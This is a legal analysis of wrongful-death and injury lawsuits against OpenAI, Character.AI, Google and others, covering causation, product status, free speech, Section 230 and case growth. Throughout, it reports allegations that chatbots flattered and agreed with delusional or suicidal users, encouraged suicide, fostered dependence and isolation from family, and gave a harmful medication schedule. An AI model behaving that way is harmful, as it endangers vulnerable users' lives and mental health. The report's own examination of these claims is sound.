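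Danish researchers led by Olsen searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose notes suggested that chatbot use might have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. Clinicians do not routinely ask about chatbots, so the study cannot show how common such harm is, and the notes do not prove that chatbots caused it. There is also evidence of benefit. In a 2024 survey by Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, 3% said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The students reported this themselves, and the survey could not include anyone who had died.

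Usage data can help either side in court. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which was roughly 1.2 million of its 800 million or so weekly users. A plaintiff can cite this number to show that the danger was foreseeable. But some people in such a large at-risk group would die by suicide whatever the chatbot wrote, so a defendant can argue that a conversation shortly before a death does not prove the chatbot caused the death.

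To estimate how often chatbots cause suicides, researchers would need to compare suicide rates among similar people who did and did not use them. None of these studies did that. Even a clear increase in risk might not be enough to show that a chatbot caused a particular death. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 non-users died by suicide in a year, compared with 15 in every 100,000 otherwise similar users. Chatbots would then account for five of the 15 deaths among users, so any one of those deaths would more likely than not have had another cause. For this reason, some courts, including the Texas Supreme Court in a 1997 case about a drug, have looked for evidence that an exposure at least doubles the risk.

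That approach comes from cases about drugs and chemicals, where the victim's body often contains no trace of what caused the illness. In a chatbot case, lawyers can compare the dated messages with medical records and testimony from family and friends to see whether a child's condition changed as the conversations did. Psychiatrists can then give opinions about why. A jury could find causation on that evidence without a population study.

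## Whether a chatbot is a product and its output protected speech

A family that can prove a chatbot caused a death still needs a legal claim that covers chatbots, and the company may argue that the Constitution or a federal statute protects it. Because the case settled, Conway's rulings on product status and speech remain provisional decisions by a single trial judge. In July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* noted that courts had still not given definitive guidance on speech.

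### Why product status matters

Strict liability applies to products, not services. A patient who sues a surgeon has to show that the surgeon was careless, but a patient injured by a defective pacemaker can sue its maker without showing carelessness. If ChatGPT is a service, the families suing OpenAI will have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care.

In California, product status also changes what each side has to prove. Under the state supreme court's 1978 decision in Barker v. Lull Engineering, a plaintiff can establish a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Or she can show that the design caused her injury, and the maker then has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. In a negligence case, the burden of proof normally stays with the plaintiff.

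Contracts also matter less in product cases. Since Greenman v. Yuba Power Products (1963), California courts have refused to let manufacturers define their own responsibility for defective products that injure people. The limits on liability in OpenAI's terms of use would therefore be a weak defence to a strict liability claim. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that some would call product liability law "highly punitive".

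If OpenAI persuades the court that ChatGPT is a service, the families will lose their strict liability claims, which are the easiest to prove, but they could still win damages for negligence. In Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl threw out the strict liability claims against Meta and other platforms but let a negligence claim proceed, and K.G.M. later won her trial on negligence. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) therefore goes too far in calling such a ruling "dispositive", meaning that it would decide the litigation.

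### Books, charts and software

Conway used an earlier Restatement. Its 1998 successor defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, also count if people buy and use them in a sufficiently similar way, but services do not. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that this wording leaves room for software. However, the Restatement is not a statute, and each state decides how far to follow it.

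In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a reference book to identify wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable because the alleged defect lay in the book's ideas, not its paper and binding. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products in lawsuits over air crashes. It compared a chart to a compass and the mushroom book to a book about how to use one. It added that software that fails to work as designed might also be a product.

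A chatbot has something in common with both the book and the compass. Its answer to a question about mushrooms resembles a page of the book, but a safety filter that fails to interrupt a conversation about suicide is more like a faulty compass.

A later case is more helpful to AI companies. In Rodgers v. Christie (2020), a mother sued the developer of a risk-scoring algorithm after a man released before trial allegedly killed her son. New Jersey courts had used the algorithm to help decide whom to release. A federal appeals court ruled that it was not a product, partly because it supplied information and guidance. Another reason was that nobody distributed the algorithm commercially, whereas OpenAI does distribute ChatGPT commercially.

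Lawyers disagree about whether courts will treat software as a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), published by the University of Minnesota's law school, says courts have typically viewed software as a service and calls it "unclear" whether they will extend strict liability to language models. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) agree that this was the prevailing view but describe a "switch in mindset from service to product" and cite Garcia as an example.

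### OpenAI's service argument and the families' reply

The coordinated California proceeding is called the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, but OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). That description has some merit, because people open an account instead of buying a copy, OpenAI runs the system on its own or rented computers and can change it at any time, and no two users get the same conversation. A California trial judge accepted a similar argument in Jacobs v. Meta (2023), finding that Facebook "is more akin to a service than a product" because it connects its users.

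The families allege that ChatGPT is a mass-market product with a dangerous design. They say OpenAI rushed it out without adequate safety testing, gave it too few safeguards and built it to be sycophantic, meaning it flatters and agrees with users even when they are delusional or suicidal. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) describes this as reframing "bad outputs" as allegations about the system's architecture.

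SCOCAblog's argument about social media supports the families. In the usual legal sense, a service is something a person does for a particular client, as a lawyer or therapist does. A social media company makes one platform and supplies it to billions of people. OpenAI likewise supplies the same few models to all its customers, and no employee exercises judgement about an individual user's conversation. It also shouldn't matter much that ChatGPT runs on remote computers, since a program that counts as a product on a disc would pose the same dangers in a web browser.

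A court may not have to decide whether ChatGPT as a whole is a product or a service. In 2023, the federal judge overseeing the social media cases in northern California asked whether each challenged function was a product, rather than classifying the platforms as a whole. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), three lawyers at BakerHostetler, write in *USA Trends and Developments* that this approach lets plaintiffs proceed "without winning a global definitional fight". They add that a company may eventually win on the law, but only after lawyers have searched its internal tests and design decisions.

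This method works best for separate features, such as age checks and parental controls. Sycophancy is harder because no engineer wrote code telling ChatGPT to agree with a particular delusion. Both National Law Review articles raise this difficulty, and one quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in April 2025 that when a model does something, "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level, why". If nobody can trace a harmful reply to a design decision, a defendant can argue that there is no design to call defective and no obvious alternative design.

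The families do not need to explain why the model chose each word if they can show that the company trained it in a way that made it too agreeable and could have trained it differently. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it had made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI could evidently recognise the tendency and reduce it without understanding every reply. California's consumer-expectations test also does not require the plaintiff to propose a safer design.

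### The case for protecting chatbot output

Suppose a court decides that ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI could still argue that the First Amendment forbids damages for what it writes.

The best-known scholarly case for protection is *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), by the law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the AI researcher Peter Henderson. They accept that an AI program has no constitutional rights, but argue that its creators may be speaking through it and that its users have a right to read what it writes and to use the program to express themselves. They give the most weight to the users' rights.

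Courts have protected listeners even when the speaker's rights were doubtful. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The justices relied on the rights of the people receiving the mail, so they did not have to decide whether foreign governments had any. Character Technologies made a similar argument in Garcia, saying that the plaintiff's claims "would impose liability for expressive content" and violate the rights of millions of users, as quoted in Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*.

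The argument from designers' choices depends more on the facts. A developer chooses training data, writes instructions about tone and values, and rewards some kinds of answers over others. In Moody v. NetChoice, the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content rules as expression, but it did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to how users behave online. A chatbot trained to follow a written set of principles is closer to the selection the Court protected, while a companion chatbot trained only to keep people talking is closer to the feeds it did not rule on.

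Evidence that OpenAI deliberately gave ChatGPT a certain manner strengthens the families' design claim, but it also makes it easier for OpenAI to call that manner an expressive choice. If OpenAI argues that nobody could have predicted what ChatGPT would write, it weakens its own claim to have been expressing anything.

Free speech groups worry most about liability for ideas. Character Technologies cited earlier suits that blamed suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and the game Dungeons & Dragons, Courthouse News reported. The defendants won both, although the appeals court in the game case relied on ordinary tort law rather than the First Amendment. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) groups the chatbot dispute with cases in which private lawsuits, rather than government regulation, threaten speech, such as Donald Trump's suit against the pollster Ann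 Selzer. Barthold's *AI and the First Amendment* (2026) argues that AI output is speech, not conduct, and that treating it as conduct would be worse because the government could then decide what answers AI may give.

These fears are reasonable when someone sues over an opinion or a work of fiction. A company facing damages for any conversation that touched on suicide might stop its chatbot from discussing *Hamlet* or helping a grieving parent. But Osbourne's song was the same for every listener. A chatbot replies to one person, who may have just said he wants to die, and it can adjust its next message to his answer. Courts have more often allowed liability for words directed at a particular person in this way.

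The law is unsettled even when a human encourages a suicide. In 2014, the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the state could punish someone for assisting a suicide through speech, but that its ban on advising or encouraging one violated the First Amendment. In 2019, the highest court in Massachusetts rejected the free speech defence of Michelle Carter, who as a teenager had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself, and upheld her manslaughter conviction.

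According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), four of the eight suits against OpenAI described in the request for coordination base a negligence claim on California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. OpenAI could cite the Minnesota ruling against the "encouraging" part of that claim, and the families could cite the Massachusetts ruling, though neither binds a California judge.

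### The case against protection

Some opponents of protection argue that chatbot output has no speaker. Anika Collier Navaroli's Columbia Journalism Review column relies on a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, which described a language model as a system that stitches words together according to probability. They wrote that a model's output "is not grounded in communicative intent", and Navaroli concludes that it is not speech.

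Law professor Peter Salib reaches the same result without relying on that account of how models work. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), he argues that companies design systems like ChatGPT to be able to say almost anything, including many things that neither the company nor the user has ever thought or believed. He compares the company to a parent, whose child's remarks are not the parent's expression. He also argues that no one can claim a right to listen unless there is a protected speaker.

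The no-speaker argument is strongest against a company that claims to be expressing itself. It is weaker against the users' claim, because people read chatbots' answers for information and ideas, and a government ban on answers about topics such as abortion or Taiwan would restrict what they could learn. Salib's theory would leave such a ban largely outside the First Amendment, which is a serious weakness. A court could avoid this problem by protecting output from censorship while allowing ordinary injury claims, but it would need to explain why the same text was speech in one case and not the other.

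Other lawyers would leave undecided whether the output is protected speech and sue only over design. Like Conway's distinction, this approach works well for a missing age check. A missing alert to a parent is only a little harder, since the alert depends on what the child has said. But if the alleged defect is that ChatGPT agreed with a user's delusions, the remedy is to change what it writes, so the claim still raises the speech question even if the problem is called "architecture".

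A company can still be liable if a court decides that its chatbot's output is speech. Courts award damages for speech in cases of fraud, defamation and bad professional advice. In Weirum v. RKO General (1975), the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station after teenagers racing to win its contest forced another driver off the road. The court rejected the station's First Amendment defence even though its broadcasts were speech. OpenAI would prefer the much stricter test for incitement, under which the speaker must intend to bring about imminent unlawful action and be likely to succeed. Which test applies may matter more than whether a chatbot's text counts as speech.

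Defamation suits against AI companies already treat chatbot output as statements for which someone can be held responsible. In Walters v. OpenAI, a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely described him as accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, shortly before Conway's order. Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* contrasts the two decisions because Conway was sceptical that a chatbot's output was speech. The contrast is less sharp than it looks because Walters had to rely on what ChatGPT wrote, since any defamation claim requires a false statement, while Garcia's claims targeted the app's design.

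### Section 230 and text that a company's own model writes

Section 230 bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by "another information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. If a user posts a threat on Facebook, the user, not Meta, created it. OpenAI's model composes ChatGPT's messages, so OpenAI appears to be at least partly responsible for creating them.

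In 2008, a federal appeals court considered the website Roommates.com, which made users answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children. The court held that Section 230 did not protect the questions, because the company had written them, but did protect the comments that users typed into a blank box. Most chatbot replies are more like the questions. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested that the statute would not cover AI-generated text, though his remark was not a ruling.

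If supplying the raw material made someone else the sole author, a newspaper could say it didn't author an article it assembled from interviews. This is a weakness in a company's argument that it isn't the author of a chatbot's output because the model learned from other people's writing and replied to a user's prompt.

Plaintiffs can also get round Section 230 by suing over a product's design. In Lemmon v. Snap (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, alleging that it had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast before a fatal crash. The federal appeals court for California held that the parents were suing Snap as the designer of a product and not as a publisher. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* calls a Section 230 defence "highly unlikely" to succeed for AI companies, citing the success of similar arguments in the social media cases.

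Character Technologies left Section 230 out of its defence in Garcia, but NBC News reported in November 2025 that OpenAI had included it among its defences to the Raine family's suit. Lawyers often list every possible defence in an answer to keep the right to raise it later, so its inclusion does not show how much OpenAI expects from the argument.

### Court rulings since January 2026

Judges have issued several rulings in chatbot cases since the parties announced the Character.AI settlement, but no reported ruling has decided, for claims of physical or psychological harm, whether a chatbot is a product or whether the First Amendment protects its output. A federal appeals ruling against Meta is also relevant to the Section 230 defence.

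| Case and court | Date | Stage | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, San Francisco Superior Court | 3 February 2026 | Request for coordination | Twelve suits against OpenAI go before one judge |
| Lyons v. OpenAI, N.D. California | 13 April 2026 | Motion to dismiss or pause | The suit continues alongside a related state case |
| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware Superior Court | 24 July 2026 | Motion to dismiss | Defamation claims over AI output continue |
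| ChatGPT Product Liability Cases | 4 August 2026 | Pretrial organisation | The judge approves the plaintiffs' lead lawyers |
| States' cases against Meta, federal appeals court | 10 August 2026 | Appeal before trial | Section 230 does not make Meta immune from the suits |

The February order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), addressed which suits belonged together. It left at least one other dispute over membership to the judge who would run the proceeding, Ethan Schulman. He does not appear to have ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product. In an August order, he appointed four co-lead lawyers, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). He told them to work together "without undue disagreement or delay" and said he would restructure the team if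 they did not.

No date for a hearing on product status or for a trial has become public. On 1 December, KQED still described the families suing OpenAI in San Francisco as learning "whether the law can hold" the company responsible (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). The issue could come before Schulman in different ways. In the social media litigation, Kuhl ruled on the companies' demurrer to a master complaint, a single document setting out the allegations common to many plaintiffs. OpenAI has already answered the Raines' complaint, so in their case a judge might not consider the issue until summary judgment or trial.

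Lyons concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. OpenAI argued that the federal suit by Soelberg's estate was too similar to a state suit by his mother's estate. Judge Richard Seeborg disagreed, writing that there was "doubt that resolution of the state court proceedings will resolve this matter", according to Courthouse News.

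Seeborg's reasoning was about managing parallel lawsuits, and he did not decide whether ChatGPT was a product. He noted that a design might contribute to a suicide without contributing in the same way to the killing of someone else, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. Both suits include strict liability claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), so a federal judge and a state judge may each have to decide whether ChatGPT was a product in cases about the same man's conversations.

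In Starbuck, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over false statements its AI allegedly made about him. *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the Delaware court refused to dismiss the suit. The ruling shows that a company can be made to defend a lawsuit over what its model writes even when the case treats the output as a statement rather than a product, but it does not help a family prove a design defect.

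### Later use of the Garcia order

Lawyers often cite Conway's order, usually as the leading example of a court applying product liability to a chatbot. It appears in the 2026 commentaries from BakerHostetler, K&L Gates and National Law Review. Some of these overstate its scope. McWaters and Stubblefield write that Conway agreed the app "was a product", but they omit that her conclusion excluded claims about the ideas or expressions within the app.

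There is much less evidence that Conway's order in Garcia has influenced other judges. Ulmer and his colleagues say courts are extending "design-centric analysis" to AI systems, but they discuss two decisions, from 2023 and 2025, and only Garcia involves a chatbot. Courts could resolve the disputes in Lyons and the San Francisco proceeding without relying on the order. According to published accounts, no court has adopted or rejected Conway's reasoning in another chatbot injury case since the settlement, though it is unclear how many judges have cited the order for smaller points.

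Most of the rulings that conflict with Conway's came earlier. Kuhl's decision and Jacobs v. Meta both date from 2023 and concern social media, so neither judge was responding to Garcia. Both could matter a great deal to Schulman because they apply California law, while Conway applied Florida's. None of the three rulings binds him.

A more direct test is under way in Florida, where OpenAI has asked a federal judge to dismiss Vandana Joshi's suit over the Florida State University shooting. OpenAI's defences to the suits over that attack include the First Amendment and the argument that ChatGPT is not a product. The judge would apply Florida product law, as Conway did, to another company's chatbot, and could accept or reject her distinction between an app's design and its ideas. But Joshi's husband was not a ChatGPT user, so OpenAI could win because it owed him no duty, and the judge would then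 not need to decide whether Conway was right.

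## Whether the settlement put pressure on OpenAI and other companies

The settlement could have influenced other companies and families even without a court ruling. If Character.AI and Google thought these claims were worth paying to end, OpenAI might decide the same about the claims against it, and families who had never thought of suing might call a lawyer.

eWeek argued in January that the settlements would press other AI companies to adopt stronger safeguards and that harmed families now had "a clearer legal pathway". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits* cited unnamed legal experts who said the industry was watching closely, including OpenAI and Meta. Neither article predicted outright that OpenAI would settle next, although that would be the clearest sign of pressure.

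Calvert also expected more lawsuits, but for other reasons. He pointed to law firms building practices around AI suicide cases, the FTC's inquiry into chatbots and the press attention it would attract, all of which began before the settlement.

### Lawsuits that came before the settlement

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, more than four months before the Character.AI deal. Their son Adam had died that April. Edelson (2026), the law firm representing the parents, calls Raine v. OpenAI the first wrongful death suit against the company. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT's GPT-4o model made Adam psychologically dependent on it and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

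Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports an allegation that OpenAI had technology that blocked users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If this is true, the parents would not have to propose a new, safer design to support their design claim, because the company was already using one for another purpose.

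Garcia's suit helped produce Raine, the first ChatGPT suit. The Tech Justice Law Project, which had worked on Garcia's case, began preparing Raine in the summer of 2025, shortly after Conway's order. It later wrote that the new suit "built in large part on the Character.AI case findings and claims", in a request for coordination filed in November 2025 and published with the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). The influence came through the lawyers' research and legal theories, months before anyone agreed to settle.

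On 6 November 2025, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven more suits against OpenAI, four in Los Angeles and three in San Francisco. Their request for coordination lists the harm alleged in each, along with Raine:

| Case | Person allegedly harmed | Age | Alleged harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | Adam Raine | 16 | Delusions, suicidal thoughts and death |
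| Lacey | Amaurie Lacey | 17 | The same |
| Shamblin | Zane Shamblin | 23 | The same |
| Enneking | Joshua Enneking | 26 or 32 (the request gives both) | The same |
| Fox | Joseph Ceccanti | 48 | The same |
| Irwin | Jacob Irwin | 30 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts |
| Madden | Hannah Madden | 32 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts |
| Brooks | Allan Brooks | 48 | Delusions |

The descriptions are probably nearly identical partly because the lawyers had to show in the document that the cases belonged together. By then they no longer represented the Raines. The Raines' own announcement in August, Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), focused on encouragement of suicide rather than delusions.

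Two more suits followed in December, both over the deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother. When the Character.AI settlement became public, OpenAI already faced at least ten suits over deaths or psychological harm, twice as many as the settlement covered. The two organisations behind the November suits had told the court they were investigating "dozens of other potential claimants" against OpenAI. Many of the suits filed in 2026 may have come from those claimants.

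### How coordination works

Each California county has its own trial court. Without coordination, judges in Los Angeles, San Francisco, San Diego and Alameda could have reached different conclusions about whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI's executives could also have had to give the same testimony several times.

A coordinated proceeding puts the cases before one judge if they share an important question of fact or law and joining them would serve the ends of justice. Lawyers send a request to the Judicial Council, which oversees the state's courts. A motion judge then decides whether to grant it, weighing factors such as the convenience of witnesses, how far each case has progressed and the risk of inconsistent rulings. If the request is granted, a second judge, the coordination trial judge, runs the litigation. Plaintiffs who sue later can ask to join.

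Each family keeps its own lawsuit, unlike in a class action, and must prove what caused its own loss. The judge can send the cases back for separate trials. In McGhan Medical Corp. v. Superior Court (1992), a California appeals court allowed coordination of about 600 breast implant suits, even though they involved different manufacturers, designs and injuries, because much of the preparation would overlap. The ChatGPT suits had much more in common, since the first eight all concerned one company and the same version of one product.

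Coordination can produce large savings. The plaintiffs' lawyers estimated that preparing those eight cases for trial would require testimony from at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. They also expected coordination to make a settlement more likely because, in their experience, mass injury cases almost always settle after courts group them. If they are right, OpenAI's cases were likely to reach settlement talks whatever Character.AI did.

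### From eight cases to 33

Kerschner and colleagues report that in December 2025 the Judicial Council assigned a judge to consider the request. Judge Stephen Murphy heard it on 30 January 2026 and granted it on 3 February, creating Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431.

OpenAI supported the request. The Raines and First County Bank, which is suing over the death of Soelberg's mother, opposed it. Murphy's order does not include their reasons, but the Raines had the oldest case and OpenAI had already answered their complaint, so joining a group of newer cases was likely to slow them down. Murphy immediately paused every case until the Judicial Council assigned a trial judge. Murphy also cancelled a 19 February hearing on OpenAI's own motion for a pause because the company no longer needed the hearing.

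Reports disagreed about how many cases the proceeding contained:

| Date | Number of suits | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2025 | 8 in the request | San Francisco Superior Court |
| 2 February 2026 | 13 | Daily Journal |
| 3 February 2026 | 12 | San Francisco Superior Court |
| 12 March 2026 | "An initial batch of 10" | Mealey's |
| 24 July 2026 | About two dozen | Swift |
| 1 December 2026 | 33 | The San Francisco Focal |

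The best figure for February is 12, the number of cases listed in the order. *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (Daily Journal, 2026) probably reached 13 by including a suit by Taylor Rose Knowlton, which was on a list the lawyers had emailed to the court. Murphy left it out because he had no evidence that the lawyers had given proper notice, though he said they could raise it again with the trial judge. It is unclear how *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (Mealey's, 2026) arrived at 10.

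At a July hearing, the plaintiffs' lawyers told Judge Ethan Schulman, who now runs the proceeding, that the total could soon reach 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). By then Microsoft was also a defendant. The total grew more slowly than the lawyers had suggested, reaching 33 by the start of December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

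### The newer lawsuits

All the suits in the Character.AI settlement concerned children, whereas most of the first eight suits against OpenAI, and many of the later ones, concern adults. Nobody has published an age breakdown of all 33 coordinated cases, but at least 11 of the California state suits against OpenAI concern adults and at least three concern minors.

Many of the adults allege that ChatGPT reinforced their delusions. In July, a man with bipolar disorder alleged that it had drawn him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). Mariah Hill, who had wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Garrett Works sued in October. They allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis, and Tech Justice Law says they are now recovering from it.

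Other families have sued OpenAI over suicides. A Canadian mother sued in June over her daughter's death, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). In October, Charbel Habib, a Lebanese civil engineer, sued over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT, without prompting, led Mathias into philosophical conversations that persuaded him that life was suffering. Habib's lawyers say Mathias had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If the evidence supports these claims, OpenAI will find it harder to blame the death on earlier problems, as it has in Raine.

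In a suit filed in late October, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive, and that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). She lived in Seattle (WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death*, 2026). Causation may be easier to prove here than in a suicide case, because doctors can explain how a change in medication leads to seizures. But because the parents object to specific advice, they will have more trouble separating their claim from what the chatbot wrote.

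These differences limit what OpenAI can learn from the Character.AI settlement about the cost of its own cases. Even if the amounts were public, a payment over a 14-year-old's death would be a poor guide to what a jury might award a 48-year-old for delusions. Jurors may also hold adults more responsible for how they used a chatbot. Barring minors from open-ended chat, as Character.AI did, would not prevent most of these claims against OpenAI.

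### Lawsuits outside the California group

Emily Lyons sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco in December 2025 on behalf of Soelberg's estate. She alleges that ChatGPT told him his mother, Suzanne Adams, was spying on him and had tried to kill him. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, had sued in state court about three weeks earlier.

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause Lyons under the Colorado River doctrine, from a 1976 Supreme Court case, which sometimes lets a federal court stand aside when a state court is handling the same dispute. Judge Seeborg denied the request on 13 April 2026. According to The Answer San Diego, he said OpenAI had treated guidance for a judge's discretion as a command. He also rejected its argument that the two estates were trying to recover twice for the same events.

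A federal ruling on Soelberg's conversations could come before Schulman's, and lawyers on both sides would study it, though it would not bind him.

Lawyers for the families suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting allege that about 12 employees thought the attacker's posts showed "an imminent risk of serious harm" and that the company's leaders overruled them (Edelson). In a separate proposed class action over privacy, a Hawaii mother accuses the company of collecting sensitive information from her children without her consent (Maxwell, 2026, *Hawaii Mother Sues OpenAI Over Children's Data*).

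Families and users have sued other chatbot makers. In March 2026, Joel Gavalas sued Google in federal court in California over the suicide of his 36-year-old son, Jonathan. He alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, drew his son into a delusional romance and encouraged him to die. Google said Gemini had told Jonathan that it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times. The suit came two months after Google settled the Character.AI cases, so the settlement might have made the company look like a more promising defendant. However, Gavalas's law firm, Edelson, had been suing over chatbot deaths since August 2025 and already knew that such a case was possible.

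The writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI on 15 January 2026, alleging that its chatbot, Grok, had produced sexualised fake images of her. The obvious trigger was the public scandal over Grok's images, which had begun in the preceding weeks, rather than the Character.AI news about a week before she sued.

### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI has not announced a settlement in any of the suits over deaths or psychological harm. No trial date in the California proceeding has become public, nor has any statement from OpenAI to its investors about the Character.AI settlement.

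OpenAI's legal strategy also looks much the same as before the settlement. In November 2025 it denied causing Adam Raine's death. Since the settlement it has tried to pause the Lyons case and asked courts to dismiss suits over shootings. This does not rule out private settlement talks, since the defendants in Garcia were still disputing jurisdiction a month before they settled. But there is no public evidence that OpenAI has moved closer to a deal.

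There is better evidence that lawsuits and publicity influenced OpenAI's safety measures in 2025. OpenAI published a post on the day the Raines sued, describing safeguards it wanted to improve, including how ChatGPT blocks harmful content and how easily users can reach emergency services. It added parental controls about a month later. The timing suggests that the suit at least affected when OpenAI announced these changes, though the company may already have been planning some of them.

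OpenAI announced or made two changes to ChatGPT soon after the Character.AI settlement. In January 2026, it began using software to estimate which users were under 18, but it had announced that plan the previous September. At the end of January, it said it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in mid-February, which was more striking because the first eight suits all concerned that model.

OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It had also tried to withdraw the model in August 2025, then restored it for paying customers after complaints from users attached to it. The pending lawsuits were another reason to remove the model, but that reason had existed since August, before the settlement. The retirement is therefore weak evidence that the settlement changed OpenAI's behaviour.

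Edelson notes that, in the week before families filed the Tumbler Ridge suits, Altman publicly apologised for OpenAI's failure to alert the police. He was responding to the shooting, not to the Character.AI settlement.

### Whether more families sued after January

The number of coordinated cases grew at about the same rate before and after the settlement, so its near tripling since February is little evidence that the settlement encouraged people to sue. Nine of the cases date from between 26 August 2025 and the settlement notices in early January, or about two a month. By 1 December 2026, the total was 33, which is 24 more in just under 11 months, or about 2.2 a month.

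This comparison is rough because lawyers filed seven of the first nine suits on the same day, some people may have sued long before their cases joined the group, and the figures omit suits filed elsewhere. Still, the figures do not show the jump one would expect if the settlement had led many families to sue.

Three of the 12 cases in the February order have 2026 case numbers. The court received notice of them between 26 and 29 January, about three weeks after the settlement became public. Lawyers usually need longer than that to find a client, read months of chats and draft a complaint, so the lawyers in these three cases had probably begun at least some of this work in 2025.

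Other explanations for the continuing growth have more support:

- **The number of users.** ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by August 2025, some 200 million more than in March. OpenAI's own estimate of how many show signs of suicidal planning is over a million a week. With so many people at risk, even a very small share of alleged injuries could produce far more than 33 suits.
- **Delay.** California generally gives people two years to sue over a death or injury. Families who lost someone in the middle of 2025 could still be filing in 2027, even if ChatGPT had become completely safe in the meantime.
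- **Publicity and advertising.** Most families will not sue until they suspect that a chatbot played a part and find a lawyer willing to take the case. News coverage helps with the suspicion, and law firms advertise for clients who have lost someone. Calvert quotes one firm's appeal: "If you or a loved one was harmed, contact us today."
- **Coordination.** A lawyer with one client can now benefit from evidence that the leading firms gather for everyone. That makes it cheaper to bring a case that would not have been worth pursuing alone.

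The number of users explains why there are so many possible plaintiffs, but publicity and access to lawyers are more convincing explanations for why particular people sued when they did. Charbel Habib suspected something was wrong as soon as he saw his son's final video, but the family waited three months for information from investigators before he found American lawyers.

The settlement added to the publicity, and the Lyon Firm used it to seek clients, so some people may have contacted a lawyer after reading about it. The fees could also help plaintiffs' firms pay for new cases, although the court approvals came only in October, after lawyers had filed most of the 33 suits. No plaintiff in the ChatGPT cases has publicly cited the settlement as a reason for suing.

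The social media verdicts are harder to discount. The number of coordinated cases roughly doubled between early February and late July, and K.G.M. won her trial in March, giving plaintiffs' lawyers a public award, which the settlement had not done. Stan argues that lawyers are now using against AI companies the methods that worked against social media companies, and that AI companies have fewer defences.

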